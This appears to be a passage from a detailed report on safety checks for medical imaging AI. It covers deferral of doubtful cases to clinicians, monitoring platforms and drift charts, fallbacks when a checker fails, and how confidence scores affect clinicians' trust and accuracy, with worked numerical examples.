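The best-known medical example is CoDoC, a Google system described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), a preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the primary model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the ground truth, so it works with any black-box model that reports a score. For a new case, it uses only the score to decide whether to accept the model's answer or defer to a clinician.

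1. Take past cases with a similar score z.
2. Calculate how sensitivity and specificity would change if clinicians, instead of the model, decided those cases.
3. Combine the two changes, using a weight λ between 0 and 1 that reflects how much sensitivity matters:

advantage(z) = λ × change in sensitivity + (1 − λ) × change in specificity

4. Defer new cases with that score if the advantage is positive.

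Suppose the past cases include 200 women with cancer and 10,000 without. The model clears every case with a score near 0.3, including 10 women with cancer and 300 without. Clinicians found 7 of the 10 cancers and wrongly recalled 30 of the 300 healthy women. Deferring these cases to clinicians raises sensitivity by 3.5 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the advantage is 1.6 points, so CoDoC would defer. With λ = 0.05, the advantage is slightly negative, so CoDoC would keep the model's answer.

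Few past cases have exactly the same score, so CoDoC smooths the data across neighbouring scores. The smoothing mattered only when data were scarce; with large datasets, a simple search for the best cut-offs gave nearly identical results.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
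|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the two-reader process | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Deferring to the two-reader process did slightly better than that process alone, with a third of the readings. The preprint's headline claim is 25% fewer false positives, though the specificities in its table imply closer to 20%. The preprint also describes the one-reader version as more accurate than double reading, but that version would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The study's tests counted a sensitivity up to five percentage points lower as "non-inferior".

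For tuberculosis, the researchers paired CoDoC with five commercial products and used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, half of them for testing. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three products and required one radiologist reading for every three or four patients. It did not improve on the two best products. To find out why, the researchers fitted the system to the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. Even then it barely improved on those two products, so no rule based on their confidence scores could have helped much. A hospital with past readings could run the same analysis before it pays for a deferral system.

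All of this was simulated. The clinicians had read every case in the ordinary way, and the researchers assumed they would have given the same opinions if they had seen only the deferred cases.

### Deferral in real screening programmes

Prospective evidence has come from simpler systems with fixed cut-offs. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed "decision referral", in which the AI classifies examinations when its confidence is high and refers the rest to radiologists. A commercial system from Vara, where several of them worked, then went into use in German screening.

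*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI system tagged 57% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, close to the 60% and 1.5% its developers had aimed for on older German data. It gave no prediction on the rest. Two radiologists still read every examination. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

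The alert appeared on 2,233 examinations and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. With AI, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These rates are statistically corrected because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some reserved it for examinations tagged normal. The uncorrected rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without.

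Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group. This is the minimum number the system missed, because any cancer the radiologists also overlooked would appear only at follow-up. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a prediction.

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, measured such later cancers. Eisemann and colleagues explain that the AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Among about 106,000 women, cancers diagnosed between screening rounds occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without (HealthDay, 2026). This is good evidence for replacing two readers with one on low-risk examinations, but the trial didn't test having no reader.

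Learned deferral has had a more mixed record since CoDoC. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested it on 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI help. The model alone was right on 92.0% of findings and the radiologists alone on 91.9%. A system that learned to choose between them reached only 92.0%. Adding a third option, a radiologist who also sees the AI's answer, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred.

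That gain needs confirmation on more patients. A version given only the finding in question, without the X-ray, did just as well. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists' opinions and treat them as one expert's, because no single radiologist had read enough of the images.

### When the clinician does no better

Deferral reduces errors only if the clinician is wrong less often than the model on the deferred cases. In the 10,000-output example, the model with a 4% error rate is wrong on 38% of deferred cases, and the model with a 1% error rate is wrong on 13%. Suppose a clinician reads the deferred cases unaided and gets 10% of them wrong. With the weaker model, total errors fall from 400 to 178, of which the guardrail missed 100 and the clinician made 78. With the better model, total errors fall only from 100 to 82. If the clinician gets 15% wrong, the better model's total rises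 to about 110, which is more than without the guardrail.

A clinician's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this figure, because deferred cases are often the hard ones. In a Dutch study of mammograms, the AI gave confident readings for 38% of examinations, and radiologists read the rest. Lead researcher Sarah Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI's readings were uncertain.

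Still, a clinician who is less accurate overall than the AI can sometimes help. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested an AI that looks for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. The AI alone was right on 84.7% of the X-rays and physicians alone on 80.8%. When the AI deferred the cases it was unsure about to a physician, accuracy was 86.9%, though the gain over the AI alone is small enough to be due to chance.

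The clinician's accuracy may also fall during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) notes that deferral methods usually assume an expert's accuracy stays constant. The study simulated experts who improve briefly as they warm up and then tire with each deferred case. In one simulation, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. If the model has a 20% chance of error on a case, deferring it to this expert would help early in the session but do harm later. The study's system, which counts the cases each expert has already received, did better than methods that ignore fatigue, but no real clinicians took part.

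### Getting the case to the right person

A deferred case needs an available clinician with the right expertise. Cardoso and colleagues set out what a hospital's deferral process should provide:

- a threshold calibrated on local cases
- a stated reason for each deferral
- automatic assignment to a radiologist, with a notification, under rules that consider sub-specialty and availability
- a count of deferred cases for each radiologist and for the whole platform
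- a link to the patient's record, so that no deferred case drops out of the workflow

They don't specify how many local cases a hospital needs to calibrate its threshold, but errors are rare enough that it would have to check many outputs. At a 4% error rate, 1,000 checked outputs contain about 40 errors. If the guardrail catches 30 of them, its true catch rate could be from about 60% to 86%. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 outputs contain only about 10 errors, so the estimate would be even less precise.

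It matters which clinician receives a case, because the first available radiologist may not be the right one. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, two or three senior readers reviewed examinations that the AI flagged as suspicious after human readers had decided against recall. They came from a pool of five readers with at least five years' experience. Such a panel is hard to convene for an overnight head scan. Sun and colleagues suggest that showing the AI's answer to whichever clinician is on duty may help most at such times, but they didn't test this on night shifts.

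The added workload depends on what would have happened without the deferral. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, a deferral adds back only the time the AI would have saved. If the AI would otherwise have decided alone, each deferral adds a full reading. At five minutes each, the 780 deferrals in the example take 65 hours and the 570 take about 48.

Counting cases also tends to overstate the time an AI system saves, because the cases it leaves to radiologists take longer. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on each of the others. If they had skipped the 57% tagged normal, they would have saved only about 43% of their reading time.

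Cardoso and colleagues also want deferral rates broken down by reason. A rise in deferrals for blurred images suggests a problem with a scanner, while a rise in disagreements between models suggests a change in the primary model, the checker or the patients.

### Unequal effects on patient groups

A single cut-off can send some groups of patients to a clinician much more often than others. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* reports that in the Dutch study, younger women with denser breasts were more likely to need a radiologist. CoDoC deferred women over 70 more often, although age was not one of its inputs. The primary model produced more false positives than the radiologists in this group, so the extra deferrals probably protected these women, though deferral may also mean a longer wait.

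It is worse when a model is confidently wrong about a group and the guardrail releases its answers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not yet have a diagnosis.

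Suppose there are 100 such patients, and the model finds the fluid in 40 and misses it in 60. Because it detects no tube, its confidence is high for 45 of the misses but only 20 of the correct answers. If the hospital defers the low-confidence answers, it releases the other 65, of which 45 are wrong. Accuracy for this group falls from 40% on all answers to 31% on the released ones, even if average accuracy over all patients rises.

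Jones and colleagues found this pattern to varying degrees in five datasets, of which only the X-rays were medical. Deferring more cases always raised average accuracy. On the X-rays, accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. In one dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap widened. Estimating confidence with dropout instead of softmax gave similar results.

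A hospital has to measure both the deferral rate and the error rate among released outputs for each patient group. Equal deferral rates would be the wrong target, because they could send fewer women over 70 to a radiologist and still release outputs in which the model confidently missed a finding.

Jones and colleagues got better results by training models to be about equally accurate in every group before any deferral. Their method requires group labels during training, and a hospital can't retrain a black-box product. The hospital could still set a stricter cut-off where it knows the model is weak, for example by reviewing more of the negative answers on X-rays that show no chest tube.

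## Safety checks run by the hospital platform for all its models

A hospital with 20 AI products could ask each vendor for an output guardrail, or it could put one set of checks in the platform, the software that connects all 20 to the hospital's image archive and the screen where radiologists already work. Commercial platforms include Aidoc aiOS, CARPL.ai and deepcOS. PACS-AI is an open-source alternative that hospitals run on their own computers. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at six Canadian centres.

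### One scan's path through a platform

The steps below use the head CT of the patient who fell as an example. They combine features of PACS-AI with the output checks that Cardoso and colleagues propose.

1. **Routing.** The platform looks for new scans in the archive about once a minute. It reads the labels in each file, such as the type of scan and the body part, and its rules send this one to the haemorrhage detector.
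2. **Version stamp.** The platform opens a record with the exact version of the detector, the time, and whether a rule or a person started the run.
3. **Model run.** The detector runs in a container, a sealed package with all the software it needs. The platform records how long the run took and whether it finished.
4. **Output check.** The detector reports no bleed. The platform applies its fixed rules to this answer, then runs a checker on the same scan, such as Stanford's group of five networks.
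5. **Release or hold.** If the answer passes, the platform writes it to the archive, where it appears beside the scan. If it fails, the platform keeps it out of the archive and assigns the scan to a radiologist.
6. **Notification.** The radiologist's worklist shows the outcome. A technical fault also sends an alert to IT staff.

A radiologist who finds no AI result needs to know whether the detector is still running, has failed or never received the scan. When a run fails or the platform skips it, PACS-AI's worklist therefore gives a reason, such as an unsupported view or a lack of memory.

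### Building the checks once

Cardoso and colleagues' main argument for the platform is cost. Nearly 700 medical AI products were on the market when they wrote in 2023, and they thought building separate quality control and monitoring for each would be too complex and expensive. Shared checks would also cover the many products with no guardrail of their own.

A shared platform saves a lot of work on some checks and little on others. Confirming that a file is a head CT, recording errors and alerting staff are much the same for every product, but detecting a wrong answer depends on what the product looks for. Stanford's five networks check only for brain bleeds, so a hospital that wanted similar protection for fractures would have to train new ones, whichever software ran them.

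The proposal also suited the commercial interests of deepc, the company behind deepcOS, which employed two of the paper's 14 authors, Moosbauer and Pfister. Both were among the four credited with equal contributions. The paper names their employer on its first page but not in the disclosures at the end. The cost argument may still be right, but Cardoso and colleagues give no measurements to support it.

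They also list what a platform should track about the running of each model:

- the model version behind each result
- run times, including any that exceed the limit agreed with the vendor
- use of processors and memory
- errors, such as running out of memory
- a log detailed enough to recreate a problem
- deferral rates
- accuracy over time, from clinicians' eventual diagnoses

Kadoury and colleagues found that the same models performed differently with different versions of PyTorch, a software library that runs neural networks, because some versions process images differently. They now supply each model with 10 benchmark exams so that a hospital can confirm before launch that the model produces the expected predictions.

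Error logs are most useful when many errors are reviewed together. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries had 607 runs in about six weeks of 2026, and 92 of them failed. All 92 failed because the study contained no images of the type the model needed. This pattern was obvious from the log, but a clinician who encountered one of the failures could not have seen it.

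### A cumulative-sum chart, step by step

The platform can also monitor a model's results as a group. Suppose a haemorrhage detector normally reports a bleed on 10% of scans, and the hospital takes 100 head CTs a day. A rise to 15% adds five positives a day, which is hard to notice because the daily count can easily vary by that much.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up these small excesses:

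S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here S_t is the running total after day t, x_t is the number of positives that day, and k is a reference value, 12.5, halfway between the expected counts before and after the rise. Days with more than 12.5 positives raise the total and other days lower it, but never below zero. The hospital investigates when the total passes a limit, here 10. In this invented example, the rise begins on day 5.

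| Day | Positives in 100 scans | Difference from 12.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 13 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 17 | +4.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 14 | +1.5 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 15 | +2.5 | 12.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of the rise, although no single day looks alarming. Even at the old rate of 10%, about one day in 50 would have 17 or more positives. A rule that required 20 or more positives in one day would raise few false alarms, but it would have only about a one-in-nine chance of detecting the rise on any given day.

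Raising the limit reduces false alarms but slows detection. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of auditing methods for clinical risk models, introduced artificial shifts in 48 monitoring runs covering 16 diseases. Doubling the limit from 4 to 8 standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. It also reduced the number of shifts detected from 41 to 38 out of 48, and increased the average detection time from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods.

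At the higher limit, each chart still gave a false alarm about once every 52 periods. A platform with 80 weekly charts, covering different models, findings and patient groups, would get about three false alarms every two weeks. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that control the false alarm rate across all the charts together.

### Whether the patients or the model changed

The rise from 10% to 15% has at least two possible explanations. The table uses the detector from the first worked example, which has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

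| | Before | More patients have bleeds | The detector gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a bleed | 5.9% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 89.7% |
| Positive results | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Positive results that are right | 53% | 71% | 35% |

The chart looks the same whether the patients or the detector changed, so someone has to review the scans to find out which. Of the 75 positives in the five days up to the alarm, about 53 would be real bleeds if the patients had changed and about 26 if the detector had. Dolin and colleagues similarly separate the test for a change in the data from the test for a fall in performance, which requires knowing the correct answers.

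The detector can also get worse while the chart stays flat. If it misses five more bleeds and raises five more false alarms, the number of positives stays the same.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients triggering a widely used sepsis model's alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which probably explains much of the rise. The researchers didn't measure the model's accuracy, so it may also have got worse. Staff had 43% more alerts to handle from 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained.

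In other cases, the hospital needs to adjust the model's settings. When Google tested its mammography system at 12 sites, it found a shift that required new thresholds, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

A chart can allow for some changes in the patients. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, first estimate p, the chance of a positive result for a patient of that age and sex. Their chart looks for a doubling of the odds of a positive result, which gives these steps:

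positive result: add log(2 / (1 + p))

negative result: subtract log(1 + p)

A positive result adds 0.64 if p is 5% but 0.29 if p is 50%, so expected findings add less. An older mix of patients should then no longer set off the alarm, but a pneumonia outbreak still could, because the adjustment covers only age and sex.

### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic uses 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors them. IT staff get automatic alerts about crashes and heavy memory use. Every week, the clinic reviews how often each algorithm ran and failed, and whether the scans or patients have changed. Once a year, it reviews each algorithm in depth and asks users for feedback.

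The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, the description of a type of MRI scan had changed, so the routing rules no longer matched it. In the other, a change to the hospital's systems had stopped scans from reaching the algorithm, and the team retired it because another model could do the job. An output guardrail could not have caught either problem, because the algorithms were producing no output to check.

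Weekly counts are less useful for algorithms that seldom run. One of the 17 averages three runs a week, so by chance alone it would have no runs in about 5% of weeks.

The team also tracks how often radiologists accept, reject or send back results. A sudden jump in responses to a body composition algorithm came from one new user, who was responding to its results by mistake while working on kidney stones. These responses can put results into a patient's record, so the team revised its training materials.

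A fourth problem, repeated crashes in an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, took much longer to solve. Staff reported the crashes individually, and each looked different. Only the 2024 annual review linked them to a new type of CT scanner, and then to the large images and thin slices it often produces. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case when the algorithm failed, compared with 19 minutes when it worked. The team no longer runs the algorithm on such scans and has been developing a new model for them.

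All four were problems with routing, software or use. The Mayo team finds wrong answers mainly through people's reports, and for three algorithms it also keeps the outlines that staff have corrected. Cook and colleagues' experience is good evidence that monitoring keeps algorithms running, but they don't give error rates, so we can tell little from it about how many clinical errors monitoring catches. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related programme at Stanford that covers system integrity, performance and impact.

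### FAMOS, a trial run with no planned failures

Mayo monitors algorithms it built itself, whereas FAMOS monitors other companies' products. FAMOS is federated, meaning each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. Luis and colleagues tested FAMOS at two NHS trusts by running stored chest X-rays through two commercial products to simulate live use. Results reached the dashboard in an average of 20 seconds.

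The researchers did not introduce any failures, and neither vendor updated its product during the study. The study therefore can't show what share of real failures FAMOS would detect, but it gives some idea of how often the system raises a signal when nothing is known to be wrong.

At the first trust, FAMOS flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual. The researchers had set the cut-off slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so it would flag a little under 10% of them whatever their quality. They report that 90% of the flagged images had quality issues, mostly poor positioning, implants or artefacts. But their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78 (85%), and they don't report how common these issues were among the 820 images that weren't flagged.

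The CUSUM charts signalled a change in three findings for one product and one finding for the other. Some or all of these signals may be false alarms. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so two charts (one for each direction) for each of 40 findings would produce about four by chance. The researchers did not correct for this.

FAMOS also tracked how often four readers at each trust accepted the AI's answers over ten sessions. Agreement stayed flat at one trust and rose from about 70% to a little over 80% at the other, although no individual reader crossed the chart's limits. The readers may have come to rely on the AI too much, or they may have learned when to trust it. The study had no correct answers to compare with the readers' decisions, so it can't show which explanation is right. Luis, the lead author, works for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

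### What radiologists do now

Few radiologists had such platform-wide checks in 2024, when Chow interviewed 16 of them in Europe and the US. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, report that ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. The usual method was to manually compare the AI's results on old cases with the radiologists' reports, mostly during initial testing rather than as routine monitoring. Only one participant used software to extract diagnoses from reports automatically.

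The researchers chose people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so monitoring was probably even rarer elsewhere. Participants complained most about a lack of time and staff. Support from vendors varied, and one participant said a vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring. Another thought hospitals should take some responsibility and not leave vendors to "mark their own homework".

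Some participants distrusted buttons that let radiologists agree or disagree with a result, because many people don't click them and those who do tend to click when the result is wrong. The Montreal figures suggest the same problem. Clinicians there rated only 15% of the reports that PACS-AI returned and approved 78% of those. Kadoury and colleagues warn that the approval rate is a biased estimate of accuracy, because clinicians look more often at flagged or disputed cases.

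### Where a shared platform falls short

Checks that work for every product tend to be basic, such as tracking run times and error counts. A chart of positive results, by contrast, makes no sense for an algorithm that removes noise from images. Language models pose a different problem because one model may do many tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring each capability centrally, across all the tasks that use it. For example, if summaries got worse in three departments at once, the shared model would be the likely cause.

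A shared platform can also spread a fault. An update to how the platform prepares images could change the results of every model that uses them, and a wrong routing rule could cut off several models at once. Separate containers reduce the first risk but not the second. But a platform can also make a shared fault easier to recognise, since several unrelated models are unlikely to fail on the same day by coincidence.

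The platform can check only what the vendor lets it receive. Vendors may restrict access to structured data or imaging outputs, according to *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*. The platform can still plot a product's answers if the product reports no confidence score.

Hospitals also need staff to respond to the alarms. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model, but says most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. PACS-AI is free, but each site has to connect it to its archive and network and provide graphics processors with at least 48 GB of memory.

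Small hospitals also take longer to detect problems because they have less data. With 10 head CTs a day instead of 100, the chart in the example would take about six weeks to detect the rise instead of four or five days. Pooling results with other hospitals would speed up detection but make a fault on one hospital's scanner harder to notice. One of Chow's participants suggested that regional imaging networks could share expertise and test cases. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* points to Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology programme that monitors how algorithms perform in real use.

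### When the checker itself fails

A checker is also software, so it can crash, run out of memory or lose its connection. Silent failures are the most dangerous, because a platform that treats the absence of a flag as a pass will approve every answer once the checker stops working. The platform should therefore count an answer as checked only if the checker returns an explicit pass within a set time.

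The hospital can detect some checker failures by counting flags. In the first worked example, the checker flagged 142 of every 1,000 answers, or about 14 a day at 100 scans a day. A day without any flags would almost never happen by chance. If a checker seldom raises flags, the hospital could test it every morning on a few stored cases whose answers are known to be wrong, much as PACS-AI tests its models on benchmark exams.

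Once the platform detects that the checker is down, it can either hold every answer or release them all labeled as unchecked. In the same example, releasing them would let 60 wrong answers per 1,000 reach radiologists instead of 12. This may be acceptable if a radiologist reads every scan anyway and the label is hard to overlook. If the AI normally clears some scans alone, the platform should hold its answers and send those scans to radiologists.

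That fallback works only if there are enough radiologists. At five minutes a scan, 100 extra scans a day would add more than eight hours of reading. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that some checkers also route urgent cases. A hospital that uses one needs another way to find those cases when the checker is down. The hospital could rehearse the fallback by turning the checker off on a quiet day and measuring how long urgent scans wait.

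Staff may have to do the work by hand until a problem is fixed. At Mayo, IT staff ran the MRI algorithm on request until the team corrected the routing rules. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends planning such fallbacks and keeping time-stamped records of inputs, outputs and errors so that staff can work out what happened.

FAMOS kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second trust's data after that period had ended. As a result, they could not analyse that trust's image quality or AI results, and they now recommend longer storage and automatic copying.

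## What clinicians are told when a check fails

A radiologist opens the head CT of the patient who fell and sees no AI result beside it. The haemorrhage detector may have found no bleed, it may not have analysed the scan yet, or a checker may have withheld the detector's result. A radiologist who assumes the result was negative may read the scan less carefully than one working without AI.

### A withheld alert and the reading queue

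Many haemorrhage detectors also do triage, so a positive result moves the scan up the reading list. Suppose 14 scans are waiting and each takes five minutes. With an alert, a new scan goes to the front. If a checker withholds the alert and nothing replaces it, the scan stays at the back and waits 70 minutes.

The organisation Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) specifies how hospital systems should exchange data. Its *AI Workflow for Imaging* (2020) lists the type of finding, its severity and the model's confidence among the factors that could change a scan's priority. A very confident negative result might lower the priority, so a bleed that the detector confidently missed could wait longer than it would in a hospital with no detector.

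The first worked example shows how much priority to give a withheld answer. The trauma centre's checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers.

| Detector's answer | Scans per 1,000 | Patients with a bleed | Share with a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, released | 170 | 162 | 95% |
| Positive, withheld | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Negative, withheld | 92 | 16 | 17% |
| Negative, released | 688 | 4 | 0.6% |

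On average, 20% of scans show a bleed. A scan with a withheld positive answer is nearly twice as likely to show one, so it should stay near the front of the queue. A scan with a withheld negative answer has close to the average chance of showing one and should keep its ordinary place. In IHE's example of a detector for collapsed lungs, the answer can be "present", "absent" or "undetermined". A platform could send "undetermined" with a raised priority whenever it withholds a positive. The radiologist may guess the withheld answer from the priority, but that seems better than a long delay.

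### What a notice should contain

Cardoso and colleagues warn that deferring a case can delay care or leave a gap in the workflow. A safe notice therefore needs to give the status, the reason, what the AI did not assess, and who must act and by when. For the head CT, it might read: "AI bleed result withheld at 02:14 because checking models disagreed. No AI assessment of bleeding. On-call radiologist to read by 02:30."

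| Status | Example of a reason | What the radiologist knows from the AI | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Run finished, checks passed | The detector found no bleed | Read as usual |
| Still running | Started at 02:10 | Nothing yet | Platform changes the status to "failed" at a time limit |
| Not analysed | Some images missing | Nothing | Read unaided; technician resends the images |
| Failed | Out of memory | Nothing | Read unaided; IT staff investigate |
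| Withheld | Checking models disagreed | The detector's answer is doubtful | Named radiologist reads by a deadline |

The notice has to name the finding because several models may analyse one scan. Otherwise, a valid "no skull fracture" result could look like clearance for the whole head. The deadline also needs a fallback, such as an automatic call to a second radiologist if nobody has opened the scan in time.

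### How imaging standards record a missing result

DICOM is the standard format for medical images and related data. IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) specifies how to store AI findings in DICOM. For a clot in the lung, a positive result pairs the code for "Finding" with the code for "Pulmonary embolism". A negative result pairs "Clinical finding not suspected" with the same "Pulmonary embolism" code. Another DICOM pattern records a negative result as "Finding: Pulmonary embolism" with a separate code for "Absent". A program that overlooked the separate code would turn the negative result into a positive one. IHE did not adopt that pattern.

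An explicit negative result lets the radiologist distinguish "nothing found" from "not analysed". IHE treats failed and unattempted runs as workflow status, which belongs in a separate record of the task rather than among the results. If a model cannot finish, the task ends as cancelled, with a coded reason such as missing images, incorrect formatting or an unsupported file type.

This arrangement leaves gaps. Systems don't usually keep task records for long, and radiologists need additional software to see them. A doctor who opens the scan a month later may find no result and no explanation of why it is missing. A task can also end as "complete" without producing a result. Results may also arrive after the radiologist has finished reading, because IHE's specification for results does not cover the signal that a scan is ready to read.

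None of IHE's categories quite fits an answer that a model produced and a guardrail withheld. The closest is a workflow in which answers wait in a separate store until a human reviewer verifies them. IHE doesn't specify how a hospital should decide which algorithms need this step. A hospital that wants "withheld" as a status will probably have to agree on it with its platform vendor. It also can't assume its products follow IHE's specification for results, which the *AI Results* page lists as still in trial implementation.

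### Hiding a doubtful answer, warning about it or scoring every answer

*Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, argues for hiding doubtful answers. Fewer but more reliable suggestions would give clinicians less to verify and fewer confident errors to bias them. The drawback is that some of the hidden answers are right, including 18 of the 50 withheld positives in the table above.

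Stanford's haemorrhage checker shows the answer with a warning. This approach preserves the information but relies on the radiologist being able to discount an answer after seeing it.

A confidence score on every answer lets clinicians judge for themselves whether to trust it. IHE reports that radiologists are very interested in such scores and might use them to filter what their screens show. Two radiologists with different filters could then see different results for the same scan, so they also need to be told when results have been filtered. Fan objects that a single number can seem opaque. A surgeon may want to know whether the doubt comes from a flaw in the image or from a lack of similar patients in the training data. A score is also misleading if its calibration fails at a new hospital, which often happens.

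The best way to handle a doubtful result may depend on whether it is positive or negative. A hospital could reasonably show doubtful positives with a warning, since they can direct the radiologist to a particular spot that takes seconds to check. It could replace doubtful negatives with a notice, since they give the radiologist nowhere to look and can only reassure.

### Experiments with confidence scores

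In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Participants read ten images without AI and ten with only the AI's answer. They then read three more sets of ten with a percentage for each diagnosis, and the last two also showed where the tumour might be. The AI was 81% accurate overall, and the researchers counted 90% or more as high confidence.

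Low confidence scores made the clinicians more cautious. Compared with answers that had no score, trust fell by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, and time per image rose by about half. According to the abstract, high confidence scores substantially increased trust, but the rise of 0.10 points was not statistically significant.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. The paper reports a significant drop of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points with low confidence. Those figures imply a margin of error about 30 times larger for low confidence than for high confidence, whereas the two margins are nearly equal for each of the other three outcomes. The table probably has the two drops swapped. If so, high confidence lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, a serious effect. The evidence would still be limited, because the researchers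 did not assign confidence at random and participants went through the conditions in a fixed order.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested uncertainty scores on a much smaller scale. Five medical experts each saw nine images of blood cells, each with the model's answer and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine answers were wrong, and the experts agreed with wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. Three of the six wrong answers had low uncertainty scores, which wrongly suggested that they were reliable. The researchers don't report how many of the 12 responses involved those three. Nobody judged the images without a score, so the experiment can't show whether the scores helped.

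The experts then saw which parts of each image had made the model uncertain. This tended to reduce their confidence in wrong answers with high uncertainty, but the effect on wrong answers with low uncertainty was mixed.

More information can also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool that lets clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics inspect the patient data behind its predictions. Their confidence rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not, and the time they took stayed about the same.

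*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports a similar rise in confidence among radiology residents. BI-RADS is the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. Residents became more confident after seeing the AI's result in 372 of 2,230 readings and less confident in 57. They changed their grade in 3.6% of the readings where their initial confidence was at the highest level, compared with 27.0% where it was at the second lowest. A warning may therefore have little effect on a clinician who has already reached a firm view.

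### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

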